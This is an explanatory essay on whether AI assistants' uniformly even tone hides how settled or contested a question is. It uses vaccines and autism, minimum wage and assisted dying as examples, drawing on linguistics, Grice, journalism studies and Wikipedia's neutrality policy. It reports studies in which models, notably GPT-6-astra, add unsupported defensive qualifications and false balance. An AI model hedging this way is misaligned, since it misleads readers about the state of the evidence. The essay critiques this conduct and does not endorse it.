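# Does a uniform neutral tone misrepresent how contested a question is?

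## What an even tone is and how questions differ in standing

Large language models, the systems behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude, tend to answer in an even tone, which is a register that stays calm, impersonal and measured whatever the question. A text's register is its overall manner, including its formality, its emotional level and the way it commits to claims. Readers expect a similar tone from an encyclopedia. But questions differ in contestedness, which is how far, and in what way, informed people disagree about them. A reader who meets the same tone everywhere may not be able to tell a settled question from an open one.

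The answers below use the same template for three questions: "Do vaccines cause autism?", "Does raising the minimum wage reduce employment?" and "Should assisted dying be legal?"

> There are several perspectives on whether vaccines cause autism. Some parents and campaigners point out that diagnoses have risen along with the number of childhood vaccines. Many scientists and health organisations respond that large studies have found no link. It is worth weighing the evidence carefully.

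> There are several perspectives on whether raising the minimum wage reduces employment. Some economists argue that higher labour costs lead employers to hire fewer people. Others point to studies that found little or no effect on jobs. It is worth weighing the evidence carefully.

> People disagree about whether assisted dying should be legal. Supporters stress a dying person's right to decide and the relief of suffering, while opponents stress the protection of life and the danger of pressure on vulnerable people.

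These examples are invented, and only measurement can show how closely real models follow such a template. The problem with them is hard to trace to any one sentence. Nothing in the vaccine answer is false, since some parents do make that argument and many scientists do reply that way. But the answer presents a hypothesis that researchers have tested and rejected in the same two-sided format, and at about the same length, as a question that still divides economists. The closing advice suits the minimum wage question, but it makes the vaccine question sound more open than it is. It is not enough for the assisted dying question, because readers cannot determine from evidence alone how much a dying person's choice should count against the protection of life.

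### Settled facts, live disputes and disagreements over values

Whether vaccines cause autism is a question of settled fact, meaning that the evidence is strong and nearly all relevant experts agree. In November 2025 a World Health Organization (WHO) committee examined 31 major studies from several countries, published since 2010, and found no causal link, according to UN News' *WHO expert group reaffirms no link between vaccines and autism* (2025). The committee had reached the same conclusion in 2002, 2004 and 2012. It also examined the aluminium salts in some vaccines, partly through a national study of Danish children born between 1997 and 2018, and found no association there either.

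People, including senior officials, can loudly dispute a settled fact. On 19 November 2025 the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) replaced its page on autism and vaccines, according to FactCheck.org's *Revised CDC Website About Autism and Vaccines Is Not Evidence-Based*. In the new version, *Autism and Vaccines*, the agency says its earlier flat denial of a link had no basis in evidence because studies have never ruled out a link for infant vaccines. The American Academy of Pediatrics objected in *Vaccine Studies Examine the Evidence* that the agency had added misleading claims. By August 2026 the US health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., had still produced no evidence of a link, according to CBS News' *RFK Jr.'s quiet hunt for autism culprits stalls*.

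This doesn't make the question open among experts. The CDC's argument rests mainly on where it places the burden of proof, and that burden is very heavy. Observational studies can make an effect implausible, or show that it must be tiny, but they can't exclude every effect in every subgroup. By that standard, hardly any negative finding in medicine would count as settled. But the episode shows that the label depends on a judgement about who the relevant experts are, and that a national health agency may contest that judgement.

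The effect of the minimum wage on employment, by contrast, is the subject of a live expert dispute, meaning a factual question on which competent experts currently disagree. Economic theory allows more than one answer. In a competitive labour market, a legal minimum above the going wage leads employers to hire fewer people. Where a few employers dominate and have kept wages low, a moderate increase can leave employment unchanged or even raise it. Much therefore depends on the size of the increase, local wages and how long after the increase jobs are counted. Researchers who study the same increase can also disagree about which places make a fair comparison. They are still disagreeing about the size of a real effect, so better data could, in principle, bring them to agreement.

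A value disagreement is a dispute that would remain even if the parties agreed on all the facts. Assisted dying may be one. On 11 September 2026 the British House of Commons rejected, by 286 votes to 270, a bill to let terminally ill adults in England and Wales choose to end their lives. Pylas (2026), in *UK lawmakers vote down bill to allow assisted dying*, reported that the government stayed neutral and members voted according to conscience, and that the House had passed an almost identical bill by 23 votes the year before. A parliament isn't a panel of experts, but its members had debated the matter for two years with much the same information, and they divided almost evenly in both votes, with opposite results.

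People objected to the bill on both moral and factual grounds. The Catholic archbishop Richard Moth called it "wrong in principle", and it is hard to think of a finding that would answer that objection. Zubir Ahmed, a member of parliament and a cancer surgeon, said it was difficult to tell whether a patient has six months to live, and reported being wrong about as often as right. A better method of prognosis would weaken his objection. So even this dispute, a fairly pure example of a value disagreement, includes factual questions.

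Many questions are more mixed than this. Consider "Does the death penalty deter murder, and should it be abolished?" Whether it deters murder is a factual question, but a hard one to resolve, because executions are rare and murder rates change for many other reasons. Whether to abolish it is largely a matter of values. People who think the state must never kill a prisoner, or that murderers deserve to die, will hold the same position whether or not executions deter murder. But the answer on deterrence would settle the matter for someone who supports executions only because they might save lives. It is also an established fact that courts have sentenced people to death who were later exonerated. "Experts disagree about the death penalty" accurately describes the dispute over deterrence, but not the question as a whole.

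### Confidence, expert opinion and type of dispute

A single sentence can convey several kinds of information about a question's standing. Suppose someone writes, "Raising the minimum wage probably reduces employment." A reader may take "probably" to express the writer's own confidence, or to hint that most economists agree. The sentence also presents the matter as a question of fact, with an answer that doesn't depend on what anyone prefers.

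A person's confidence in a claim can differ from the level of agreement among experts. Imagine an economist who has spent years studying payroll records and is 90% confident that a planned increase will eliminate jobs, while knowing that colleagues in the field are evenly split. A reader who hears only about the economist's confidence, or only about the split, is missing something important. The disagreement may be a reason for the economist to be less confident, but that confidence need not equal the share of experts who agree, because the economist may have data the others lack or may have found a flaw in a method they rely on. Conversely, a person who has never looked into a subject may feel only 60% sure of something that nearly every specialist accepts.

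A speaker is linguistically calibrated when the certainty their wording conveys matches how often such claims are correct. For example, claims they present as 90% likely turn out true about nine times in ten. Even a perfectly calibrated speaker could fail to tell an audience that experts disagree.

A question can also be uncertain without being disputed. Suppose ten economists each think there is a 50% chance that the planned increase will cost jobs, or that five of them put the chance at 95% and the other five at 5%. The average is 50% in both cases, and "it is uncertain whether the increase will cost jobs" would be a natural summary of either. But in the first case the economists agree that nobody knows, while in the second they are split into two camps, each of which thinks the other is badly mistaken. A reader deciding whom to trust, or whether to wait for more research, would want to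 know which case it was.

The type of dispute adds something that neither number captures. A person can be 95% sure that assisted dying should be legal, and a survey can find what share of doctors or philosophers agree. Neither figure tells a reader whether the opponents have got some fact wrong or are giving more weight to something else. (Some philosophers hold that moral questions have correct answers, in which case the 95% might be a probability like any other. It would still not be one that a better employment survey or clinical trial could settle.)

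### How English marks standing

English has many epistemic markers, words and phrases that show how certain a claim is or where it comes from. In *Stance and engagement* (2005), the linguist Ken Hyland describes hedges, such as "possible", "might" and "perhaps", as devices for holding back full commitment to a claim, and boosters, such as "clearly", "obviously" and "demonstrate", as devices for expressing certainty. "Raising the minimum wage may reduce employment" contains a hedge. Replacing "may reduce" with "clearly reduces" commits the writer much more strongly to the same idea.

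To see how writers use these devices, Hyland searched 240 research articles from eight disciplines, about 1.4 million words, and checked each case in context. Context matters because the same word can have different functions. For example, "possible" is a hedge in "it is possible that the treatment helps", but in "this scale makes it possible to compare results" it only describes what the scale allows. Hyland draws this distinction in *Metadiscourse* with examples from student dissertations. The articles had 14.5 hedges and 5.8 boosters per 1,000 words. Hedging varied considerably by field, with 20.0 hedges per 1,000 words in marketing and 8.2 in mechanical engineering.

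Those figures only partly reflect how sure each field is of its results. Philosophy had more hedges than any of the science and engineering fields, but it also had the most boosters of all eight fields, at 9.7 per 1,000 words. Hyland's explanation is that engineers and natural scientists can take shared methods and background for granted, whereas writers in the humanities and social sciences have to make their evaluations explicit. Individual writers also have their own reasons. A sociologist who wanted a strong, committed voice told Hyland, "even when I'm uncertain I want to be behind what I say".

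Hedges also reflect more than uncertainty. Ulmer, Lorson and colleagues (2025), in *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty*, review evidence that people hedge to be polite, especially to someone of higher status, and to limit the blame if they turn out to be wrong. Language models can do something similar. Liao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Defensive Writing in GPT Models*, gave 12 models paragraphs from computer science papers and asked them to revise each one so that it would hold up under peer review. They then counted the qualifications that had no support in the material the model had received. In paragraphs analysing results, OpenAI's GPT-6-astra wrote 1.30 of these per 100 words, compared with 0.04 in the human-written originals. When the researchers gave it the same evidence but asked it only to polish the text, the extra qualifications disappeared. Two doctoral students compared a sample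 of the rewrites with the full papers and found that most of the added qualifications were redundant, but that the model was mostly right when it withdrew a claim outright. Not every model did this, and Claude Opus 5.5 added almost no unsupported qualifications in that test. Still, a "may" in a model's answer is, on its own, weak evidence that the facts are in doubt.

A writer can also commit to a claim without a marker. "Vaccines do not cause autism" has no booster, but it sounds certain. Ulmer and colleagues give the example "Mo will pass the exam", which already expresses some confidence. If writers hedge to avoid making a flat claim, then leaving out the hedge makes the claim flat. Writers therefore usually use a bare assertion for whatever they take to be beyond argument. Writers don't normally say that Paris is clearly the capital of France, and "clearly" can suggest that somebody needs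 persuading.

Attribution reports who holds a claim without asserting it, as in "most economists say" or "according to the committee". It is the main device for conveying the spread of expert opinion, but it also lets writers avoid taking a position. A writer who says "some economists argue that jobs will go" makes no claim about jobs. The specimen answers consist almost entirely of attributed claims, and their quantities are vague, since "some economists" is true whether 5% or half of economists hold the view.

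Writers can also show a stance without any special vocabulary. Hyland notes that they can do so through subordination, contrast and the position of a statement in the text. "Although some studies find job losses, others find none" and "Although some studies find no job losses, others do find them" report the same studies but lean in opposite directions. In a longer answer, the order of the views and the space given to each can have the same effect. In the vaccine specimen, they suggest that the competing views have nearly equal standing.

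English has no comparably neat device for marking the type of dispute. The word "should" in a question is a weak clue that values are involved, since "Should I take aspirin for this?" is mostly about facts. A writer who wants to convey that a disagreement would continue even if the evidence were settled generally has to state it explicitly, and an answer built from "some argue" and "others argue" omits this.

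### Emotional evenness and evenness of commitment

A text can be "even" in two senses. It is emotionally even if it shows little feeling about its subject, and even in commitment if it backs every claim to the same degree. Linguists have long kept feeling and certainty apart. In *Styles of stance in English*, Biber and Finegan (1989) counted markers of stance, the expression of attitudes, feelings, judgements or commitment, in 500 spoken and written British texts. One of their 12 categories covers affect, and separate ones cover certainty and doubt. Hyland likewise distinguishes hedges and boosters from attitude markers such as "unfortunately", which express a reaction to a claim without changing how likely the writer takes it to be.

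A text can have either kind of evenness without the other. "I am terrified, and I have no idea whether the treatment will work" is full of feeling but takes no position on the treatment. The WHO committee's conclusion on vaccines shows no emotion but takes a very firm position. The CDC's page is just as calm, with numbered references and a timeline of official reviews, and it takes the opposite position. A reader judging by tone alone would have no reason to prefer one over the other.

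One of the six styles that Biber and Finegan identified, "Faceless", has few stance markers of any sort. Removing these markers from factual claims leaves mostly bare assertions, which commit the writer fully, even though the prose can look like the most neutral kind available. An assistant that wrote this way about everything would sound calm, but it would also sound as certain about the minimum wage as about vaccines. The specimen answers are just as calm but err in the other direction by committing to nothing on any of the three questions.

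## The case that an even tone misleads

People speak differently depending on whether they are stating an established fact, a tentative judgment or a personal opinion. A pharmacist who knows that two medicines are dangerous together will tell a customer "no, don't take both". The same pharmacist might say "I'd be a bit careful with that" about a combination that few people have studied, and will probably begin an opinion about banning cars from the high street with "if you ask me". Liu and Ren (2026) observe in *Epistemic Stance Flexibility Probing* that people constantly switch between reporting expert opinion and stating their own views, mostly without effort. They offer this as background to an experiment on models and don't test it, but few people would dispute it.

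Listeners who are used to hearing tone vary with the claim treat tone as evidence about the claim. If a writer uses one tone for everything, readers may form beliefs that no sentence in the text expresses.

### Implicature

The philosopher Paul Grice used the term "implicature" for what a speaker conveys without stating it. *Logic and Conversation* (Grice, 1975) starts from the idea that talk is normally cooperative. A cooperative speaker gives as much information as the exchange requires, doesn't say things without adequate evidence, stays relevant and speaks clearly. Hearers assume the speaker is doing all this, so when a remark seems to fall short, they look for something the speaker might believe that would explain it.

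In one of Grice's examples, two people are planning a trip through France. One asks where a friend lives, and the other answers, "Somewhere in the South of France." The questioner needs a more specific answer, but speakers are also expected not to say things they lack evidence for. So the questioner concludes that the speaker doesn't know which town it is, although the speaker never said so.

A reader can reason the same way about the specimen answer that begins "There are several perspectives on whether vaccines cause autism". The reader asked a yes-or-no question, and a cooperative writer with good grounds for a plain "no" would have written that, because it is shorter and more informative. The reader therefore concludes that the writer lacks those grounds. If the writer is a system trained on a large share of everything ever published, the reader could easily conclude that nobody has them.

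Grice points out that an implicature can be false even when everything the speaker said is true, because it comes from how the speaker puts the matter. This is why the vaccine answer is so hard to fault line by line. Grice also distinguishes openly flouting a maxim from quietly breaking it. A reviewer who writes that a singer "produced a series of sounds that corresponded closely with the score of" a song is being long-winded on purpose, and readers understand that the singing was bad. A speaker who breaks a maxim quietly gives hearers no such prompt and, as Grice says, may mislead them. An assistant that commits to less than the evidence supports, in its usual pleasant voice, is much more like the speaker who breaks a maxim quietly.

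An answer can mislead a reader even if the language model that wrote it has no beliefs or intentions, as long as the reader takes the answer to come from something cooperative. Implicature in Grice's full sense may require a speaker with beliefs and intentions, since his definition includes what the speaker thinks the hearer can work out. There is also some evidence that people interpret remarks roughly as Grice described. *Computational models of pragmatic reasoning* tested programs that interpret a remark by looking for an explanation of why the speaker put it that way.

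This 2026 study found that a program built on Grice's maxims matched human responses better than a language model's direct answers did, although this advantage disappeared when the program used GPT-4o. People were also more reluctant than the program to judge that a speaker had broken a maxim. If they are as charitable to chatbots, they will look for a reason behind a chatbot's wording before concluding that there is none.

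### A small model of the reader

An example with invented numbers shows how an even tone can mislead. Suppose a reader doesn't know whether a question is settled or disputed, and gives each a 50% chance. The reader sees a calm, flat statement, such as "Raising the minimum wage reduces employment", and believes that writers use that tone for 90% of settled questions and 30% of disputed ones. Out of 100 questions, half of them settled, the reader expects 45 flat statements about settled questions and 15 about disputed ones. Since 45 of those 60 statements concern settled questions, the reader's belief that the matter is settled rises from 50% to 75%.

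In general, if p is the reader's prior belief that the question is settled, a the share of settled questions that get the flat voice, and b the share of disputed ones, then

belief after reading = pa / (pa + (1 − p)b).

When a tone is equally likely for every kind of question, a and b are equal and cancel, leaving the prior, p. The tone carries no information about which kind of question this is, so the reader should keep the prior.

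If the writer in fact uses the flat tone for everything, the reader should have stayed at 50%, and went to 75% only by assuming that the tone varies. An even tone therefore misleads only people who make that assumption, and only experiments on readers can establish whether they make it. The assumption is at least plausible. *Epistemological Fault Lines Between Human and Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes fluency and confidence as cues that people routinely use to judge credibility, and cites a mock trial in which jurors rated more confident witnesses as more credible and more expert.

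The effect also depends on what the reader already believes. With the same assumptions about tone, a reader who starts at 99% ends at 99.7%, and one who starts at 1% ends at about 3%. The tone would hardly change a labour economist's belief. It most affects readers who don't know how contested the question is, who also have the most reason to ask.

### Three errors that pull in different directions

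Using a flat voice for everything makes disputed questions look settled. The other common even tone, the two-sided template, has the opposite effect. Suppose writers give a calm two-sided answer whenever they don't use the flat voice. The reader above then expects two-sided answers to 10% of settled questions and 70% of disputed ones, so seeing one lowers the reader's belief that the matter is settled from 50% to 12.5%. This shift is larger than before because the reader thinks writers seldom give two-sided answers to settled questions. An assistant that used the template to answer whether vaccines cause autism would therefore make a settled fact look debatable.

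An even tone can also make value judgements look like findings. "The benefits of legal assisted dying outweigh the risks" has the same grammar as "The benefits of the measles vaccine outweigh the risks". Trials and disease records can support the claim about measles, given that almost everyone wants fewer children to die of it, but no trial could do the same for the claim about assisted dying, because people disagree about the values themselves. A reader who expects the impersonal voice for 90% of findings and 30% of value judgements will, by the same calculation as before, become 75% confident that the claim about assisted dying is a finding.

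Hedging every claim would make a sentence about the minimum wage more accurate, since "may reduce employment" is closer to the state of the field than "reduces employment". But it would also turn the correct statement "Vaccines do not cause autism" into "Vaccines may not cause autism", and it would produce "Assisted dying may be wrong", which sounds as if the research were still under way. Removing every hedge would correct the vaccine sentence, but it would overstate the evidence on the minimum wage and make "Assisted dying is wrong" sound like an established result.

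The model gives the same answer for settled and disputed questions. The table shows this reader's average belief that a question is settled, under four ways of choosing the voice.

| How the writer chooses the voice | When the question is settled | When it is disputed |
|---|---|---|
| Varies it as the reader expects | 69% | 31% |
| Always flat | 75% | 75% |
| Always two-sided | 12.5% | 12.5% |
| Flat for a random 60% of questions | 50% | 50% |

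With the random mixture, the reader's average belief is exactly right, since half the questions are settled, but the reader is no better at telling which half. Any rule that ignores whether a question is settled will give the same figure in both columns, however much hedging it includes.

### The same complaint about newspapers

In *The Uncensored War* (1986), a book on coverage of the Vietnam War, the press scholar Daniel Hallin divided political discussion into three spheres. Rosen (2009), a press critic, explains how journalists behave in each. In the sphere of consensus, they feel no need to present opposing views or stay disinterested. In the sphere of legitimate controversy, which covers elections and debates in Congress, they treat balance as a supreme virtue. They keep views in the sphere of deviance out of the news or present them as unacceptable.

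If Hallin is right, people who follow the news have long been used to reading balance as a sign that a question is open to debate. Journalists can also put a question in the wrong sphere. Rosen argues that many of them treated George W. Bush's case for invading Iraq as consensus and its opponents as deviant, even though a case for war always belongs in legitimate debate. The flat statement about the minimum wage similarly presents a debated question as settled, while a two-sided answer about vaccines does the reverse.

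Hallin's spheres correspond only loosely to settled facts, live expert disputes and value disagreements, because they follow what the political mainstream accepts, whatever the evidence. Rosen's examples of consensus propositions include "Lincoln was a great president", which is a value judgement, and the claim that anyone can succeed in America wherever they come from, which research on social mobility could contradict. Reporters can state both in the voice they use for facts.

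In *La objetividad como ritual estratégico*, the Spanish translation of a 1972 article, the sociologist Gaye Tuchman asked why journalists use the balanced format. She drew mostly on observations of a daily newspaper with a circulation of about 250,000. She concluded that objectivity worked as a "strategic ritual", a set of routines that protected reporters from missed deadlines, libel suits and reprimands from their superiors.

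Her main example is a senator who claims that the United States is behind the Soviet Union in developing a certain missile. The reporter can't check this before the deadline, and perhaps not at all, but it is a fact that the senator said it, even if the claim is false. So the reporter asks the secretary of defence, who gives a conflicting account, and prints both. Over the following days a general, a peace campaigner and a government spokesman add their own versions, and the newspaper ends up publishing five incompatible accounts that appear equally likely to be true. The reporter can cite this procedure as proof of objectivity, but readers have to decide what to believe with very little evidence.

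In Tuchman's explanation, the reporter balances the story for reasons that have little to do with how settled the missile question is. The reporter would write the same kind of story if the senator were plainly wrong. Language models can do something similar, as when GPT-6-astra added unsupported qualifications to paragraphs that had to pass peer review. A format that writers adopt to protect themselves is poor evidence about the subject, but readers can't tell from the text why the writers adopted it.

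*Explanation sensitivity to the randomness of large language models* (2024) connects Tuchman's ritual with the style that journalism textbooks teach, which includes impersonal sentences, neutral vocabulary and regular citation of sources. According to the paper, this style applies to news reports but not to editorials and columns, so a newspaper reader can often recognise a value judgement by the page it is on. Chatbot users usually don't have that help, because an assistant typically answers a question about vaccines and one about assisted dying in the same window.

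Rosen also criticises "the view from nowhere", a phrase from the philosopher Thomas Nagel. He applies it to journalists who present their lack of a position as a reason to trust them, often by placing themselves midway between two camps. But the midpoint is also a position, and the evidence doesn't support it on whether vaccines cause autism.

### How far anyone has applied this to AI

*Ontologies in Design* (2025) found something close to the view from nowhere in several older chatbots. Microsoft's Copilot generally presented its answers as objective and free of personal belief. Google's Bard generated a statement that it aimed for neutrality but had an underlying stance because of its training data and algorithms. The paper examined the assumptions behind such answers, not whether readers could tell a settled question from an open one.

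*Beyond "Made with AI"* (2026) makes an argument with the same structure as the model above. It describes generative AI as creating a "pooling equilibrium", an economist's term for a situation in which different kinds of sender all give the same signal, so the signal no longer separates them. Polished prose used to take effort and knowledge, but now expert testimony and fabrication can be equally polished. The paper's argument is about reliable and unreliable text, and applying it to settled and disputed questions is an extension.

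*Saying More Than They Know* (Bakhshi, 2026) comes closest to making this case. It uses Grice's maxims to argue that the weight of an assertion should be in proportion to the evidence behind it. Bakhshi compared 75 argumentative texts by human experts, 75 by other human writers and 75 by four language models. One measure was "performed hesitancy", which is wording that sounds uncertain without connecting the uncertainty to any evidence. The models' texts had about 11 instances per 100 sentences, compared with about 6 in the experts' texts. The models also spread rhetorical devices more evenly through a text, and 24% of their texts ended by leaving the question open, compared with under 3% of the experts'.

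These results fit the idea that models mark doubt and emphasis partly out of habit. But Bakhshi measured evenness within each text and didn't compare settled questions with disputed ones. A language model did the annotation without a systematic check against human coders, and the prompts included an instruction to "engage honestly with uncertainty", which may have affected how the models hedged. The full argument, with its three errors, is still mostly the old complaint about the press applied to language models.

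### Whether readers would learn to ignore the tone

People who have used an assistant for a year may learn that it always sounds even and stop reading anything into its tone. In the model, if the reader is sure that the assistant uses this tone for everything, belief stays at 50%. If the reader thinks there is an even chance of this, and otherwise makes the usual assumptions, belief rises to 59%.

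Readers could quickly learn that an assistant's tone never changes, but only if they have some independent idea of how often it should. Suppose a reader starts with a 10% suspicion that the assistant is always flat, and knows that half of the questions are disputed. A writer who varied the tone would then be flat 60% of the time and would rarely give ten flat answers in a row, so after ten the reader should be about 95% sure that the assistant is always flat. If the reader instead believes that 95% of the questions are settled, a varied writer would be flat 87% of the time, and the same ten answers raise the suspicion only to 31%. People who ask mostly about subjects they don't know are in a poor position to judge how often the tone should change.

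They would also have to learn each assistant's habits separately. *Why I Tried to Measure How AI Speaks* put ten questions on geopolitical and humanitarian topics, in Italian, to five models and found recurring differences in tone and framing, with some models leaning towards journalistic description and others towards empathy or legal reasoning. The study is small, with one answer per question and a single coder, but it is evidence against a single "AI voice" that people could learn once. Ulmer and colleagues suggest that models probably lack people's relatively consistent vocabulary for expressing certainty and doubt, which would make even one assistant's habits harder to learn. And when someone pastes an answer into an email or a school report, the next reader may not know that an assistant wrote it.

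A person who knows that an assistant sounds calm about everything may still find a calm answer reassuring. *Beyond "Made with AI"* cites research in which AI literacy did not reliably lead people to check facts, and Ulmer and colleagues warn that a chatbot's cooperative, non-confrontational tone may make users less watchful.

A notice could partly correct this mistake, and do so faster, because speakers can cancel an implicature. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paul Grice* gives the example of telling a driver who is low on fuel that there is a station around the corner. The driver will assume it is open, unless the speaker adds, "but I don't know whether it is open." An assistant could likewise state that its tone doesn't indicate how settled a question is. If readers remembered and believed this, they would stop drawing the false conclusion, but they would be back at 50% and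 would have to find out some other way whether the question was settled.

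## The case for keeping the tone even and stating the difference in words

A writer can keep an even tone and still tell readers how contested a question is. An encyclopedia can state in the same tone that the Earth orbits the Sun and that historians disagree about why Rome fell. The answers below, also invented, address the same three sample questions in the same tone as before, but they now state how contested each question is.

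> No. Researchers in several countries have run large studies looking for a link between vaccines and autism and have found none. Nearly all experts on the subject consider the question settled.

> Economists disagree about this. Some studies find job losses after an increase, and others find little or no effect. The effect seems to depend largely on the size of the increase and on local wages, and better data could narrow the disagreement.

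> That depends mainly on values. Some facts matter, such as how well doctors can predict a death, but people who agree on those facts still disagree about how to weigh a dying person's choice against the protection of life.

All three answers are calm and impersonal, yet a reader could hardly mistake one kind of question for another. If they work, the original template failed because it left something out, which can be added without changing the tone.

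The argument is much stronger for keeping emotion even than for keeping commitment even. The three answers differ in commitment, since the first opens with a flat "No" and the second commits to very little. Anyone who defends only emotional evenness has accepted a large part of the complaint against the even tone. They still deny that the voice should also become firmer, warmer or more tentative to suit the question, as the pharmacist's does.

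People who study neutrality often treat tone as separate from how firmly a text asserts its claims. *Grokipedia vs Wikipedia* (2026), which used language models to rate the neutrality of encyclopedia articles, gave the models an eight-part definition that lists an even, impartial tone separately from not stating seriously contested assertions as facts. *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval* (2026) sorted people's reasons for disliking AI answers on political subjects into categories, including inappropriate tone (such as preachy or flippant language), overconfident framing of contested claims, and false balance (presenting two sides as comparable when the evidence strongly favours one). So at least some readers object to how an answer represents a dispute, not just to how it sounds.

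### Reasons not to put the difference in the voice

A confident or indignant voice can persuade readers without giving them a reason to change their minds. It works equally well for a false claim, and whoever trains the assistant controls it. A sentence such as "nearly all experts regard the question as settled" may also persuade people, but it gives them a reason they can examine and reject. Keeping the tone even removes one way of pushing people, though it doesn't solve the problem entirely, since the CDC's page on autism and vaccines gains authority from its calm tone.

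This is more serious because so many people use the same assistant. A newspaper columnist who sounds too sure about the minimum wage competes with other columnists who sound sure of the opposite. If one assistant sounds slightly too sure of the same view in every conversation, it pushes everyone who asks in the same direction, and their errors don't cancel out.

Other people can also check an explicit statement. If an assistant writes that most economists expect job losses, a critic can look for a survey of economists and quote the sentence in a complaint. It is much harder to show that an answer sounded 10% too certain. *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale* (2026) describes a flowchart for judging whether answers on US topics are neutral. Two of the faults it covers are false equivalence between strong and weak evidence and "asymmetric attribution", such as stating one side's view outright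 and introducing the other side's with "critics claim". A reviewer can point to the words that create the asymmetry. But the same asymmetry would be a fault in an answer about the minimum wage and correct in one about vaccines, so the reviewer still has to know how contested the question is.

Tone is also an unreliable way to show how contested a question is, because companies keep adjusting it for other reasons. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026) list four changes to the tone or phrasing of ChatGPT's "Instant" models between January and mid-March 2026. One made answers "more measured and grounded in tone", and another reduced both unnecessary caveats and "overly declarative phrasing". Users can also choose a base style and tone. The sentence "Economists disagree about this" means the same thing in any of these styles, but if a firm voice were the signal for a settled fact, its meaning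 could change with every update, and a user who chose a gentler style might lose the signal altogether.

### Wikipedia's rules, applied to single sentences

Wikipedia's volunteer editors have worked for many years under a "neutral point of view" policy that combines an even tone with explicit statements of each view's standing. *Recommended Practices for NPOV Research on Wikipedia* (2025) quotes a sentence from the English version of the policy that calls for both an impartial tone and due weight, which means giving each view space in proportion to its standing in reliable sources. The table applies the main rules to sentences on the specimen questions.

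| Rule | A sentence that breaks it | A sentence that follows it |
|---|---|---|
| Do not state opinions as facts | The assisted dying bill was wrong in principle. | The Catholic archbishop Richard Moth called the assisted dying bill "wrong in principle". |
| Do not state seriously contested assertions as facts | Raising the minimum wage reduces employment. | Economists disagree about whether raising the minimum wage reduces employment. |
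| Do not state facts as opinions | The World Health Organization believes that vaccines do not cause autism. | Vaccines do not cause autism. |
| Attribute views to particular holders | Many people doubt that doctors can tell how long a patient has left. | Zubir Ahmed, a surgeon and member of parliament, said it was difficult to tell whether a patient has six months to live. |
| Give due weight | Health agencies say vaccines do not cause autism, while campaigners say they do. | Vaccines do not cause autism, although some campaigners maintain that they do. |
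| Use nonjudgemental language | The House of Commons shamefully threw out the bill. | The House of Commons rejected the bill by 286 votes to 270. |

Only the last of these rules is mainly about emotional tone. The others cover how firmly to state a claim, when to attribute it, and how much weight to give each view, so an editor who wrote calmly but ignored them would still break the policy. The rule against stating facts as opinions, which applies directly to the vaccine specimen, bars editors from attributing an uncontested fact to someone, or wording it so that it looks contested, unless the topic is the disagreement itself.

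Due weight is hard to show in one sentence because it also covers how much length and detail each view gets, where it appears and what stands next to it. Editors judge a view by its prominence in reliable sources, not by its popularity with the public or among themselves. They usually leave out the views of tiny minorities. An assistant often can't, because the user has asked about one. The nearest equivalent is an article about such a view, which may describe it at length if readers can always tell which parts are the minority's opinion and what the majority thinks.

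The policy works less well for disagreements about values. When reliable sources conflict on a factual matter, editors are supposed to treat the competing assertions as opinions. Unresolved factual disputes among experts and disagreements about values therefore both appear as attributed views, and editors don't have to say that better data might resolve the factual disputes but not the disagreements about values. Attribution can also understate agreement. In the policy's example, an article shouldn't state that genocide is evil, but may report that a named person has described it as the epitome of human evil. A reader who knew nothing else about the subject might think this was only one person's view.

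### How well models have applied the policy

Ashkinaze, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing Like an AI*, tested whether language models could apply the part of the policy on biased wording. They used pairs of passages from Wikipedia's history. Each pair contained an edit that a Wikipedia editor had considered biased and that editor's neutral rewrite. GPT-4, ChatGPT 3.5 and Mistral-Medium each classified passages from a set of 300 as biased or neutral. Half were biased, so guessing would have been right 50% of the time.

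The best combination of model and prompt correctly labeled passages as biased or neutral 63% of the time. Including the full text of Wikipedia's guidelines in the prompt did not significantly change any model's accuracy. ChatGPT 3.5 labeled too many passages biased (83% when given no examples), while Mistral-Medium too often labeled biased passages neutral.

In one of the mistakes, GPT-4 classified a passage as biased for stating an opinion as a fact, although the passage only reported that an advertisement had called Barack Obama a hypocrite. The model reacted to a strong word and missed the attribution. An assistant that can't reliably distinguish asserting a view from reporting one will have trouble following most of the rules in the table.

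GPT-4 did better at rewriting than at judging. Ashkinaze and colleagues gave it 200 biased passages and asked for neutral versions under four sets of instructions. On average it removed 79% of the words that Wikipedia's editors had removed, but the editors had removed only 37% of the words it cut. It made about 14 changes per passage, compared with the editors' four. One passage began with "Unfortunately" and explained why few people in Java use a certain language. The editor replaced only "Unfortunately". One of GPT-4's versions deleted that word but also changed "especially because" to "possibly because", which makes the explanation less certain. Tone and commitment may be separate in principle, but a model told to neutralize the tone of a passage can also change how strongly it commits to a claim.

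When 147 American crowdworkers compared the rewrites without knowing their source, they chose GPT-4's as the more neutral about 70% of the time. They also found GPT-4's versions more fluent, and the researchers suggest that its many small changes to grammar and style may have influenced the ratings. Readers' judgment that a text is neutral is therefore weak evidence that it represents a dispute correctly.

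These models are several generations old, and current ones would probably do better. The passages came without the rest of the article, and each "correct" answer was one editor's judgement. The experiment also left out due weight, which matters most for telling settled questions from disputed ones. Judging it requires knowledge of the sources as well as sensitivity to wording.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic ask for

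OpenAI's Model Spec describes how the company wants its models to behave, partly through fixed rules and partly through defaults that apply unless a user or developer asks for something else. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) explains that some defaults are easier to change than others. Tone and style are "implicitly steerable", so a model can become more playful when a user is joking. Truthfulness and objectivity change only on an explicit instruction, which keeps any shift "transparent and legible". A user who writes angrily about vaccines might therefore get a gentler reply, but shouldn't get a different account of the evidence.

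The argument for an even tone depends on separating voice from content. That separation doesn't itself require an even tone, since the voice can follow the user's mood as long as the facts stay the same. OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec* summarises the "Seek the truth together" part of the Model Spec as not steering users with an agenda and being objective by default. A user can still ask for one side of a case. The outline in *On OpenAI’s Model Spec 2.0*, a review of the February 2025 version, lists a separate default for presenting perspectives from any point on a spectrum of opinion.

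In its 18 August 2026 revision of the Model Spec, OpenAI clarified how models should handle false or unsupported premises. The question "Which vaccine causes the most autism?" contains one. An answer that compared vaccines would mislead the user whatever its tone, and one that began "There are several perspectives on this" would be little better.

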